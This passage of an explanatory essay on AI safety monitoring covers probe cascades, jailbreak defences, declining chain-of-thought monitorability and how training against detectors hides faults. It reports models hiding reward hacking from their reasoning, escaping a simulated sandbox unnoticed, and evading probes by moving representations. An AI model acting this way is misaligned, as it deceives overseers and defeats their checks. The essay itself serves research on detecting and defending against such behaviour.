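Several safeguards can combine into a strong defence if their misses are independent. Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Six independent safeguards that each miss 30% of faults would achieve that, since $0.3^6$ is about 0.07%. But if all the safeguards share a blind spot that contains 1% of the faults, they can't catch more than 99%, however many there are.

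White-box and black-box methods can end up with the same blind spots in several ways. In AuditBench, the same AI agent interpreted the evidence from every tool. If the agent never considers hardcoded test answers, it may overlook evidence of them in both a list of features and a transcript. Developers may also train a probe and a text classifier on the same imitation examples of sabotage, and both may then miss sabotage that looks different. A model that recognises a behavioural test and behaves well could pass it, and a deception probe could also find nothing, because the model isn't deceiving anyone at that moment.

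The closest evidence to a measured correlation comes from work on misuse by customers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that aim to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared a probe on the model's activations with external classifiers, separate language models that read the conversation's text. The probe and an external classifier agreed less about which conversations were the most suspicious than two external classifiers did. Combining the probe's score with an external classifier's, with roughly equal weights, also let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

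This supports the idea that activations contain a signal that text classifiers lack. It doesn't give a value for $r$ in the formula, because $r$ concerns misses and the researchers ranked scores. The attackers were also people writing prompts, and the model had no incentive to hide anything.

No comparable figure seems to exist for hidden faults. AuditBench's results would allow a rough estimate, since it ran both kinds of tool on the same 56 models, though the shared agent would probably inflate the correlation. The sandbagging game provides only two cases. Cedar evaded the black-box methods but had high probe scores, while Oak evaded both.

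### Cheap checks that call expensive ones

Two safeguards that each miss 30% of harmful cases independently will together miss only 9% if somebody investigates whenever either one raises a flag. But this also means investigating the false alarms of both. If each flags 5% of harmless cases independently, together they flag almost 10%. A company that monitors millions of conversations can't investigate that many, and it can't afford to have a large model read every conversation either.

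The usual solution is a cascade of a cheap check and a more expensive one, like the system that screens Claude Fable's traffic for hacking requests. But if the second check never sees what the first one lets through, an incident escapes when either of them misses it. The share that escapes is then $m_1 + m_2 - P(\text{both miss})$, and correlation has the opposite effect:

| Correlation of misses | Escapes if either flag is enough | Escapes if both must flag |
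|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

A probe whose errors are uncorrelated with another check's is useful when the two run side by side, but can be a disadvantage when the probe decides which cases the other check examines. Developers can reduce this problem by making the probe very sensitive. Its false alarms do little harm, because they only trigger the second check and don't block the user.

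In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, a small language model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the screening uses about 0.33 units and the second stage averages 0.10, so the screening accounts for 77% of the total. Replacing the small model with a probe removes almost all of the screening compute, because the probe uses activations the monitored model has already computed. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to roughly 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier figure. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

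The probe is designed to work while the model is still writing. It averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so one token with an unusually high score can't set off an alarm. Its training also lets it treat the opening of a conversation as harmless when the conversation turns harmful only later. Without either of these measures, about three times as many attacks succeeded.

The second stage uses the probe again, together with an external classifier. When Anthropic ran the complete system in the background on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation of these classifiers. The false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, since nearly all the traffic is harmless.

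Nobody has a list of all possible jailbreaks, so the system has no equally simple detection rate. Anthropic paid people to attack it and counted serious vulnerabilities, attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The attackers found about 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. In over 1,700 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

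This is impressive, but the testing may have blind spots. The paid attackers also found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme found one with a lot of effort and automated tools. More hours from the original attackers might not have revealed the same weakness.

Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they look much like the common, legitimate requests of people who defend computer systems.

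A standard probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt had a nearly total blind spot for attacks in long prompts, missing 99% of them. If 50 tokens of a 50,000-token prompt are malicious, they contribute only a thousandth of the average, so even very high scores on them barely raise it. Running the probe again would not catch these attacks, because it would compute the same average.

Kramár and colleagues fixed this by changing the probe to average its scores over windows of ten tokens and take the highest average, so a short malicious passage counts in full however long the prompt is. The new probe missed 3% of the long-prompt attacks, even though its training data contained no long prompts. The researchers could find and remove this blind spot because they had labelled examples of long attacks to test on, which researchers usually lack for a model's own hidden faults.

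Their cascade also avoids the weakness of requiring two flags. Let $p$ be the probe's score for a prompt, with a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The probe decides the clear cases in both directions, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides the rest. With Flash handling only about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash did when it judged every prompt, and it avoided most of Flash's cost. (The error score counts both misses and false alarms and puts the most weight on false alarms.)

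The cascade's result differs from Flash's only on prompts where the probe was confident and disagreed with Flash. Using the better-informed judge less often can therefore lower the error only if the probe was right more often than Flash on those prompts, at least after weighting the errors. The lower error is indirect evidence that the probe and Flash don't make all the same mistakes. The error bars are wide, though, so the advantage could be partly luck.

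Neither company has made its model safe from determined attackers. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the prompt in response to the defence. Existing jailbreaks still got past every method they tested more than 1% of the time. The researchers also studied only users' prompts, so their probes can't detect when the model answers a harmless request with sabotage.

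OpenAI uses the same structure to look for faults in its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that checks the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form the lowest layer, called layer 0, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people. Finding a model's own faults is closer to the safety problem than blocking dangerous chemistry questions, but it also has the fewest examples to train on.

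A cascade doesn't need white-box tools. After overlooking the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is good evidence about break-ins that leave such signs in the transcript, but the first scan would have filtered out any others, so Claude would have missed them however reliable its judgement was.

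### When models write down less of their reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. For most of 2025, having a second language model read it was a strong alternative to using a probe to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that this can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Nanda agreed at the time, and considered it an easier way to make progress than interpretability. He expected that a model working at the limit of its ability would need to write out its intermediate steps, which would make it hard to leave out the important parts.

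One researcher in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, doubted that this would last. He replied that the models that most needed controlling might well reason in ways people couldn't observe, so his group's research assumed that nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Models have since become much better at solving problems without writing anything down. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. Think Fast, an earlier project that used data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that the horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran the same tasks on Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026, and roughly estimated its horizon at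 15 to 40 minutes. The uncertainty is large because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of the wider uncertainty range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

OpenAI's own tests support this. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its chain of thought, compared with previous models. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, called the trend deeply worrying because such monitoring is a core part of the company's safety strategy and has "no good substitute now". Lindsey, at Anthropic, names Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.2 as examples of the trend.

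The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the same trend across companies. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how AI systems might become harder to oversee. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) used the institute's tests of new models to report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

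The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技 [ifeng Technology], 2026) reports that Astra, without writing out its working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and has no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

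Models may also write differently when they know someone is reading. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

AISI also measured how well a monitor does without written reasoning to read. It had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for DERWENT, the code name of a newer model whose developer AISI didn't disclose.

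The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 16% is more relevant to how often this model would escape unnoticed when asked, while the 45% is more relevant to a model that wants to escape. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. This fits Nanda's expectation that models need written reasoning for the hardest tasks. But models can now do harder tasks without it, and a scheme that takes a capable person half an hour to work out may no longer have to appear in the text. Somewhat reassuringly, OpenAI found that when its agents tried to tamper with their own logs or weaken the monitoring of internal work, they still described this openly in their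 written reasoning. METR found no evidence that any had successfully falsified their reasoning.

A white-box monitor, such as a probe, can become more valuable as a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, even if the monitor itself doesn't improve. Suppose a monitor that reads the reasoning misses 10% of incidents, and a probe with independent misses catches 30%. Adding the probe catches another 3% of all incidents. If the first monitor's miss rate rises to 40%, the same probe catches another 12%. The developer is still worse off overall, because the share of incidents that both miss rises from 7% to 28%.

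Even this gain depends on the misses staying independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the probe in the second case would catch about 5% more incidents, not 12%. The correlation might well rise as models improve. A model that can carry out a harmful step almost automatically doesn't need to write about it, and may not form the explicit internal plan that a deception probe learns to recognise. But a model that does half an hour's planning in its activations has to represent the plan there somehow. Anthropic's natural-language reader has already detected suspicions of being tested that Claude didn't write down, but no published test has measured how many unwritten plans such a tool would catch.

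## What happens to a detector once developers act on it

A detection rate describes how a tool performs on one set of models. Once developers use the tool to decide which models to keep or how to train them, the models change, and a growing share of the remaining faults are ones the tool can't detect.

Some researchers think this leaves a partial tool with very little value. A comment below the blog post *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* puts this view bluntly. A reader had argued that making a traitor annotate their own thoughts makes a coup harder to plan, even if others can check only some of the notes. The commenter replied that most of an interpretability technique's value for alignment lies in being able to "guarantee that we didn't miss anything". Without that guarantee, the commenter argued, developers can't put any optimisation pressure on the tool, and even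 trying new designs until one raises no visible problem counts as pressure. On this view, a partial tool is useful mainly as a step towards a comprehensive one.

Suppose every design a developer can think of has one serious fault, and a tool catches 90% of such faults. The developer tries designs until one passes, which takes about ten attempts. That design also has a serious fault, which the tool missed, so the tool has only delayed the developer in settling on a faulty design.

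A guarantee that a detector misses nothing dangerous would be very hard to get. For example, researchers who found the part of a network that does its planning would also have to show that no dangerous planning happens elsewhere.

### Discarding a model or training it to pass

One safety researcher has used a short calculation to argue that trying new designs is very different from training a model against the tool, though the comment puts them in the same category. In the calculation, developers have a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one without dangerous faults. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass while still being misaligned.

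If developers train models with a penalty for failing the test, training will probably find that small change. Nearly every model then passes, but still only about 10% of them are aligned.

Alternatively, developers can save the test for the end. They throw away any model that fails and train a new one from another idea, picked at random. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

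The researcher compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. If you ask strangers in the street, most of those who can do it will speak French, but once a poster offers a prize for the translation, people who don't speak French will look it up.

If the assumptions hold, the commenter was wrong to rule out all optimisation pressure, since discarding failures makes an aligned model five times as likely. Discarding failures also uses the test far less than training against it does. In this example 18% of models pass, so developers train five or six on average to get one that passes, and they learn only whether each one passed. Training against the test can use it at thousands of updates, each adjusting billions of weights to lower the penalty.

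Discarding models that fail helps much less when good ideas are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Combining several weak tests could help more, though less so if they miss the same faults. Each independent test of this strength that a model passes doubles its odds of being aligned, so passing seven would turn odds of 1 to 99 into 128 to 99, or a chance of about 56%.

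Discarding models is also expensive. Even with the original numbers, there is a 55% chance that the first three models all fail. A company that has spent billions of dollars on each might well release one of them instead of training a fourth.

### When training ideas fail together

The calculation assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. That is unrealistic, because the ideas come from the same community, often from the same people, and many will be variations on one approach. Alignment might also turn out to be easy, in which case many of the ideas will work, or hard, in which case almost none will.

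Suppose it is equally likely that none of the ideas work or that 20% of them do. The average is still 10%. If none work, any model that passes is misaligned. If 20% work, then out of 1,000 models 200 are aligned and 180 of those pass, while 800 are misaligned and 80 of those pass, so a model that passes has a 180 in 260 chance of being aligned, or 69%. A developer who keeps trying will get a passing model sooner or later in either case, so the overall chance that it is aligned is

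$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.69 \approx 35\%$$

This is lower than 50% because the developer ignores what the failures reveal. Each failed model is evidence that none of the ideas work, so the chance that a passing model is aligned depends on how many failed before it:

| First model to pass | Chance that it is aligned |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50% |
| 5th | 38% |
| 10th | 21% |
| 20th | 4% |

If the ideas worked or failed independently, every row would be 50%. At the opposite extreme, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A developer who tries ideas until one passes then ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as with no test, so the commenter's objection is right in that case.

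The test would still be useful to a developer who is willing to stop. In the table's example, a developer who gives up after three failures releases a model only 43% of the time, and 48% of the released models are aligned, compared with 35% for a developer who never gives up. So when ideas fail together, a detector is useful largely because it shows developers that their whole approach isn't working. For the same reason, outsiders who hear that a model passed an audit should ask how many earlier versions failed it.

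### Developers don't search at random

Real developers look at why a model failed and change the training recipe, rather than choosing their next idea at random. This makes the search faster, but also more likely to produce models that pass the detector while still having faults.

Machine learning developers have long dealt with a milder form of this problem. They usually keep some data out of training, called a validation set, and use a model's score on it to choose between training recipes. If they do this often enough, the score starts to overstate how well the model performs, but in practice this is much less of a problem than overfitting to the training data. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because developers can detect this overfitting by collecting new labelled examples, whereas nobody can label which models have hidden goals.

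How much revising helps depends on what it does to the misaligned models. In the original example, 820 of the 1,000 models fail the test, 810 of them misaligned and 10 aligned. Suppose developers revise all 820 until they pass. Let $q$ be the share of the 810 that become aligned along the way, while the others stay misaligned and merely become undetectable. The share of all 1,000 models that end up aligned is then

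$$\frac{90 + 10 + 810q}{1000} = 0.10 + 0.81q$$

Training against an easily fooled test makes $q$ about zero, which gives 10%. If one revision in ten removes the fault, the result is 18%. Revising beats discarding, which gives 50%, only if $q$ is above 0.49, so about half of the revisions that silence the alarm must also remove the fault.

Nobody knows $q$ for real faults, and it is hard to measure. In an online exchange about alignment methods, one researcher suggested that if models learn to game a detection tool, developers could keep iterating until they have a more robust one. Another replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had made progress or trained away their signal, and called this more or less the central difficulty of the whole problem. The first agreed that this is tricky and takes some paranoia.

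### Signals that may be worth training on

A critic of the original calculation rejects the rule that developers should never train on a signal of alignment. The chance that a passing model is aligned depends on two things, how well the test separates aligned from misaligned models and how common aligned models were to begin with:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

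The first fraction on the right is the strength of the test, which is 9 in the original example. Training on the signal usually lowers it, but may also raise the second fraction. Whether training beats holding the test back depends on which effect is larger, as some invented numbers show:

| Use of the signal | Aligned before the test | Strength of the test | Aligned after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
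| Held back | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trained on, hides faults | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Trained on, removes many faults | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Trained on, some of each | 30% | 3 | 56% |

In the third row, every model passes the test, so the test has become worthless. The developer is still better off than in the first row, however, and needs to train only one model instead of five or six.

The critic thinks this is most plausible early in training. A weak model may not be able to fake good values, so rewarding signs of them could actually give it those values. If values tend to persist as the model becomes more capable, it would stay aligned even once it could fool the test. But if alignment is hard by default and values don't persist, the same training would only produce a model that is good at passing the test.

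Some signals become harmful when developers train on them. For example, a mostly aligned model might admit its small mistakes, while a misaligned one might admit nothing. If developers reward models for confessing to few mistakes, honest models are less likely to pass than dishonest ones. The strength of the test then falls below 1, and choosing a model that passes raises the chance of choosing a misaligned one.

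The critic also suggests a better use for discarded models than training new ones until one passes. Developers can train test models they never intend to release, use the detector to learn which training methods produce faults, and then use the best method to train the model they release. The detector still guides this search, so developers could end up choosing a method that hides faults. But they can compare many cheap test runs and investigate why one method does better, which they can't do with a single expensive model.

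### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a real example of training against a signal, in a passage quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

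During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who watched only the vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. This 10% fall is much smaller than the fall in vocabulary, which must therefore have happened mostly because the model used fewer such words per shortcut or in other contexts. A monitor that looks for particular words would have lost far more of its ability to catch shortcuts than one that interprets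 the reasoning, but even a perfect reader could catch at most 64% of the shortcuts by the end, down from 89%.

Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. Whether the penalty also caused the rise in hacking is less clear, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on anyway.

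Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. But a mistake in the set-up more than tripled the share it didn't mention, even though nobody was trying to make the model hide them.

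An earlier experiment on coding agents suggests that the effect of training against a monitor depends on how much pressure is applied. Researchers added a monitor of the agents' written reasoning to the training reward. A little of this pressure made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with more of it they kept cheating and learned to hide their intentions. The monitor's alarms became rarer in both cases, so developers who want only the first effect can't use the alarms to decide when to stop.

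### Training on internal signals

Both results are about written reasoning, not activations. Activations may be harder to falsify because they carry out the model's computation, whereas a model can write one thing and do another. But training can make a detector miss information without falsifying the activations, by moving the information somewhere the detector doesn't measure.

Suppose a probe scores each activation $h$ as $w \cdot h$ and flags scores above 2. In a toy network with two numbers per activation, $w$ could be $(1, 0)$, and the model could represent an intention to deceive as $h = (3, 0)$. The probe flags this activation because its score is 3. If developers add the score to the training penalty, training can rotate the representation to $(1, 2.83)$, which has the same length but scores only 1. The later layers learn to use the new direction, and the model deceives as before.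 A real activation with 8,000 numbers has 7,999 independent directions at right angles to the one the probe measures, so training has many ways to move the representation out of the probe's view.

Goodfire warns of a similar failure with gradient surgery, a technique in which developers remove the part of each training update that points along a chosen concept, such as an SAE feature. Goodfire says this will eventually fail if the training data rewards learning the concept, because the model will learn another way to express it. The company states this as a general principle without giving a measured failure rate, and it is promoting an alternative in which developers use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each piece of data.

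The principle suggests when training on an internal signal might work. If deception earns no reward in training, the model can lose it without losing reward, and a light penalty on a probe's score could be enough to remove it. If deception does earn reward, training favors keeping it and changing only how the model represents it. This second case includes the shortcuts in Google's run, because reward hacking earns reward by definition. In the earlier formula, $q$ should therefore be higher for faults that nothing else in training rewards.

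Training against one signal may also weaken others. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped the agent find document-trained faults, but slightly hindered it when the models had been trained more strictly against confessing, even though nobody had trained them against those tools. This could have other explanations, such as the agent following up misleading evidence. The rules of the sandbagging game forbade training against probes, so Cedar's high probe scores there don't show how a probe would do against an opponent who was free to do so.

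### Keeping a detector informative

When a detector flags a fault that persists because training rewards it, the safest response is to remove the reward. Developers who find that a model cheats on coding tasks can repair the tests it exploits, and the detector's score then falls only if the model cheats less. Similarly, correcting the malformed data behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies does not reward the model for changing the natural-language reader's descriptions. Penalising any description that mentioned Russian could have taught the model to produce activations that the reader described differently, even if it still replied in Russian.

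Developers who train on one tool's signal can keep other tools out of training. Suppose training against one test has made all 1,000 models pass, though only 100 are aligned. A second test with the same 90% accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to whatever the training changed, would pass 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models. A model that passes the second test then has a 50% chance of being aligned, the same chance the first test would have given if developers hadn't trained against it. If the training also taught the models to evade the second test, the benefit shrinks or disappears, so the second test should work as differently as possible from the first.

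A detector reserved for testing soon stops being an independent check if developers consult it every week. Each time they revise a model because of its results, they are using it to shape the model, even if it never appears in the training objective. To limit this, developers could decide in advance how often to use it and record every result, including failures. They could also have a separate team run it and report only whether the model passed, which gives those training the model less to optimise against.

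Developers also have to control what the model learns about the auditing tools. A model that learns during training that it will be audited might try to hide its faults, which is much easier if it has also learned how the tools work. It may have no way to learn this if its training data doesn't describe the tools and its training objective doesn't use them. These conditions are hard to arrange, because researchers publish their methods and models are trained on text from the internet. Developers could filter out papers about the tools, but that would make the model less useful for interpretability research.

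Developers can also introduce this pressure by accident, as Google did, so they need to check what their automated graders can see. They also need to measure how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning before they rely on reading that reasoning. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

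Planted faults can help developers tell whether training repaired a model or only made its fault harder to detect. After changing the training, developers can plant a known fault in a copy of the new model and run the detector on it. If the detector used to find that fault in 60% of audits and now finds it in 20%, a clean result on the new model is much weaker evidence than the old figure suggests. But if the detector still finds the planted fault reliably, that doesn't prove the original fault is gone. Training may have moved the original to a new place in the activations, while the planted one appears where the detector looks.

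Another approach is to study the training process. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. If developers knew that one type of task caused most of the increase in deception, they could change that task instead of penalising signs of deception. But to measure how common deception is at each stage of training, they would still need a detector that the model hadn't already learned to evade.

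## What it would take for readings to keep pace with larger models

A detector can fall behind even if nobody has trained a model against it, because developers keep building models larger than the one it reads. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as models scale. There is no agreed way to measure this gap, though, so it is unclear what winning Amodei's race would mean.

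### Three things "keeping pace" could mean

Keeping pace with larger models could mean that each year tools find the same share of a model's features, miss the same number of faults, or miss faults that carry the same total risk. The growth rates below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the number of features in the leading model triples every year, and the number that researchers can read only doubles. The share they can read then falls from 40% to about 27% after one year and 18% after two, even though by then they can read four times as many features as when they started.

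If readings triple as well, coverage stays at 40%, but the number of unread features triples each year. The same is true of faults, if a model's faults multiply along with its features:

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in the model | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Faults caught, if the catch doubles each year | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Catch needed to keep the detection rate at 40% | 4 | 12 | 36 |
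| Catch needed to keep the number missed at 6 | 4 | 24 | 84 |

To keep missing only six faults, the tool would have to raise its detection rate from 40% to 80% and then to 93%. Faults may not multiply like this, because better training could leave a larger model with fewer of them.

Risk also depends on how much harm a missed fault does. If $N$ is the number of faults, $m$ the share that the tool misses and $h$ the average harm from a missed fault, then

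$$\text{risk} = N \, m \, h$$

Suppose $N$ stays the same but $h$ doubles every year, because people give more capable models more access and responsibility. To hold the risk steady, a miss rate of 30% must fall to 15% after one year and 7.5% after two. If $N$ also triples each year, the miss rate must fall to 5% and then 0.8%. A team that kept its miss rate at 30% could truthfully report that its tools were keeping up with the models, even though the risk was growing sixfold a year.

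Conversely, coverage can fall sharply without increasing the risk, if the features nobody reads have nothing to do with dangerous faults. So researchers can keep up either by reading faster or by making sure that the few features they read are the ones involved in dangerous faults.

### AI agents as labour

If the number of features triples each year and the budget doesn't grow, the cost of reading each feature has to fall by two thirds a year. Human researchers can't speed up that much every year, but AI agents might.

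Labeling features is already cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports using GPT-4.1 to label 540 features of a small Llama model for about $5 and to score the labels for another $45. At that combined price of about 9.3 cents per feature, labeling and scoring the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $2.8 million, and a billion features would cost about $93 million. That is a lot of money for a research group, but not for a company that spends billions on a model.

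*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that a more careful labeling procedure costs about $0.006 per feature, or under $0.13 with frontier models. Starting from an ordinary label, an agent writes 12 new prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the model and revises the label based on the mistakes. One feature was first labeled as expressions of knowledge in technical troubleshooting, but after a few rounds the agent found that it responded to informal French.

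A revised label beat the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the revising, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each feature had one original label and up to four revised ones, and a win for any revised label counted. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are therefore about what chance would produce, and GPT-4o mini's lower figure suggests that its revisions often made the labels worse.

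*Multi-shot AutoInterp* offers better evidence that revising helps. Its agents predicted the activity of hard-to-interpret features 7.7% more accurately than current methods. They also explained a feature that had baffled the researchers, finding that it responds to parallels between concepts. But in another project, an agent that could test its guesses and steer the model only matched the standard one-shot method. Human experts scored below both, which raises doubts about what the scores measure.

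Labelling also requires someone to choose which features to look at. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can search for relevant features when given two groups of prompts to compare. When the researchers asked about explosives, the system found a direction in the activations that seemed to matter for refusals. Suppressing this direction weakened the model's refusal to a prompt about explosives, but left its harmless answers and an unrelated refusal intact.

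This is close to what a safety auditor would want, but someone had to think of explosives first. The agents are also worse at writing good tests for abstract or context-dependent features, and an intention to sabotage work only when nobody is checking is highly abstract and context-dependent.

Testing an agent on known work can make it seem better at research than it is. Goodfire told an early version of its agent to look for interesting SAE features in a model trained on genomes, and the agent found one that human researchers had already described in a preprint. The agent may have rediscovered the feature independently, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that such agents may reproduce published findings from memory or make informed guesses. The agents in that study seemed competitive with human experts at explaining the roles of model components in six tasks,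 until a closer look showed that the experts' explanations could be subjective or incomplete.

Researchers can also reduce how much there is to read. Anthropic trained an SAE on activations averaged over whole turns. If 100 features are active at a time, this SAE yields 100 activations for a 500-token answer instead of 50,000. A judge model preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a full description of the turn. They were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, at 74% against 95%, because they lose specific words and phrases that an auditor might need.

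Developers could check whether agents are keeping up by tracking the cost of each *correct* label on abstract features whose meaning they already know, such as features for planted faults. If that cost falls more slowly than the number of features rises, agents won't keep coverage constant, even if the average label gets much cheaper.

### Readers built from the model they read

Labelling features one by one may be the wrong approach if another language model can answer questions about an activation. A developer can build such a reader from a copy of the new model, so the reader grows with the model. Anthropic's natural-language reader and the activation oracles that AuditBench tested both start from such copies.

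Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, explain how to make one. The oracle receives a question in ordinary text, with placeholder tokens where the activations should go. After the second layer, the researchers take the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder and add the activation $v$ that they want to read, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

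They then train the oracle on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions the model was following, and some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. The rest are questions about which words came just before or after the activations. The last kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

Training the tool took 10 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion. If the compute required keeps growing roughly in proportion to the model's size, it will remain tiny compared with the compute needed to train the model itself.

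The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep secrets. In one test, the model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. The oracle had trained only on the original model's activations, yet it could read the secret-keeping version's without further training. More varied training data helped in most tests, which is encouraging for scaling the method up.

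The main weakness is that an oracle often guesses wrong and doesn't express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix this with better training questions, activations from several layers and a stronger injection of $v$. On their new benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the oracle's answers contained fewer invented details. They still describe the gains in capability as marginal.

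They also suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping only the answers on which at least 80% of the attempts agree. On the secret-word task this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle then answered only 19.4% of the questions. Only about 18% of all questions still got a correct answer, so the filter discarded more than half of the correct ones. That could suit an auditor who needs a few reliable leads, but not a monitor that mustn't miss anything.

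A second problem is that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text, as any black-box reader could, instead of reading the model's thoughts. Bauer and colleagues designed their benchmark to limit this, but they concede that in many settings reading the model's written reasoning could give the same insight. They think the approach "may scale well with model capabilities", but they have not yet measured whether it does.

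### Does a copy have an advantage?

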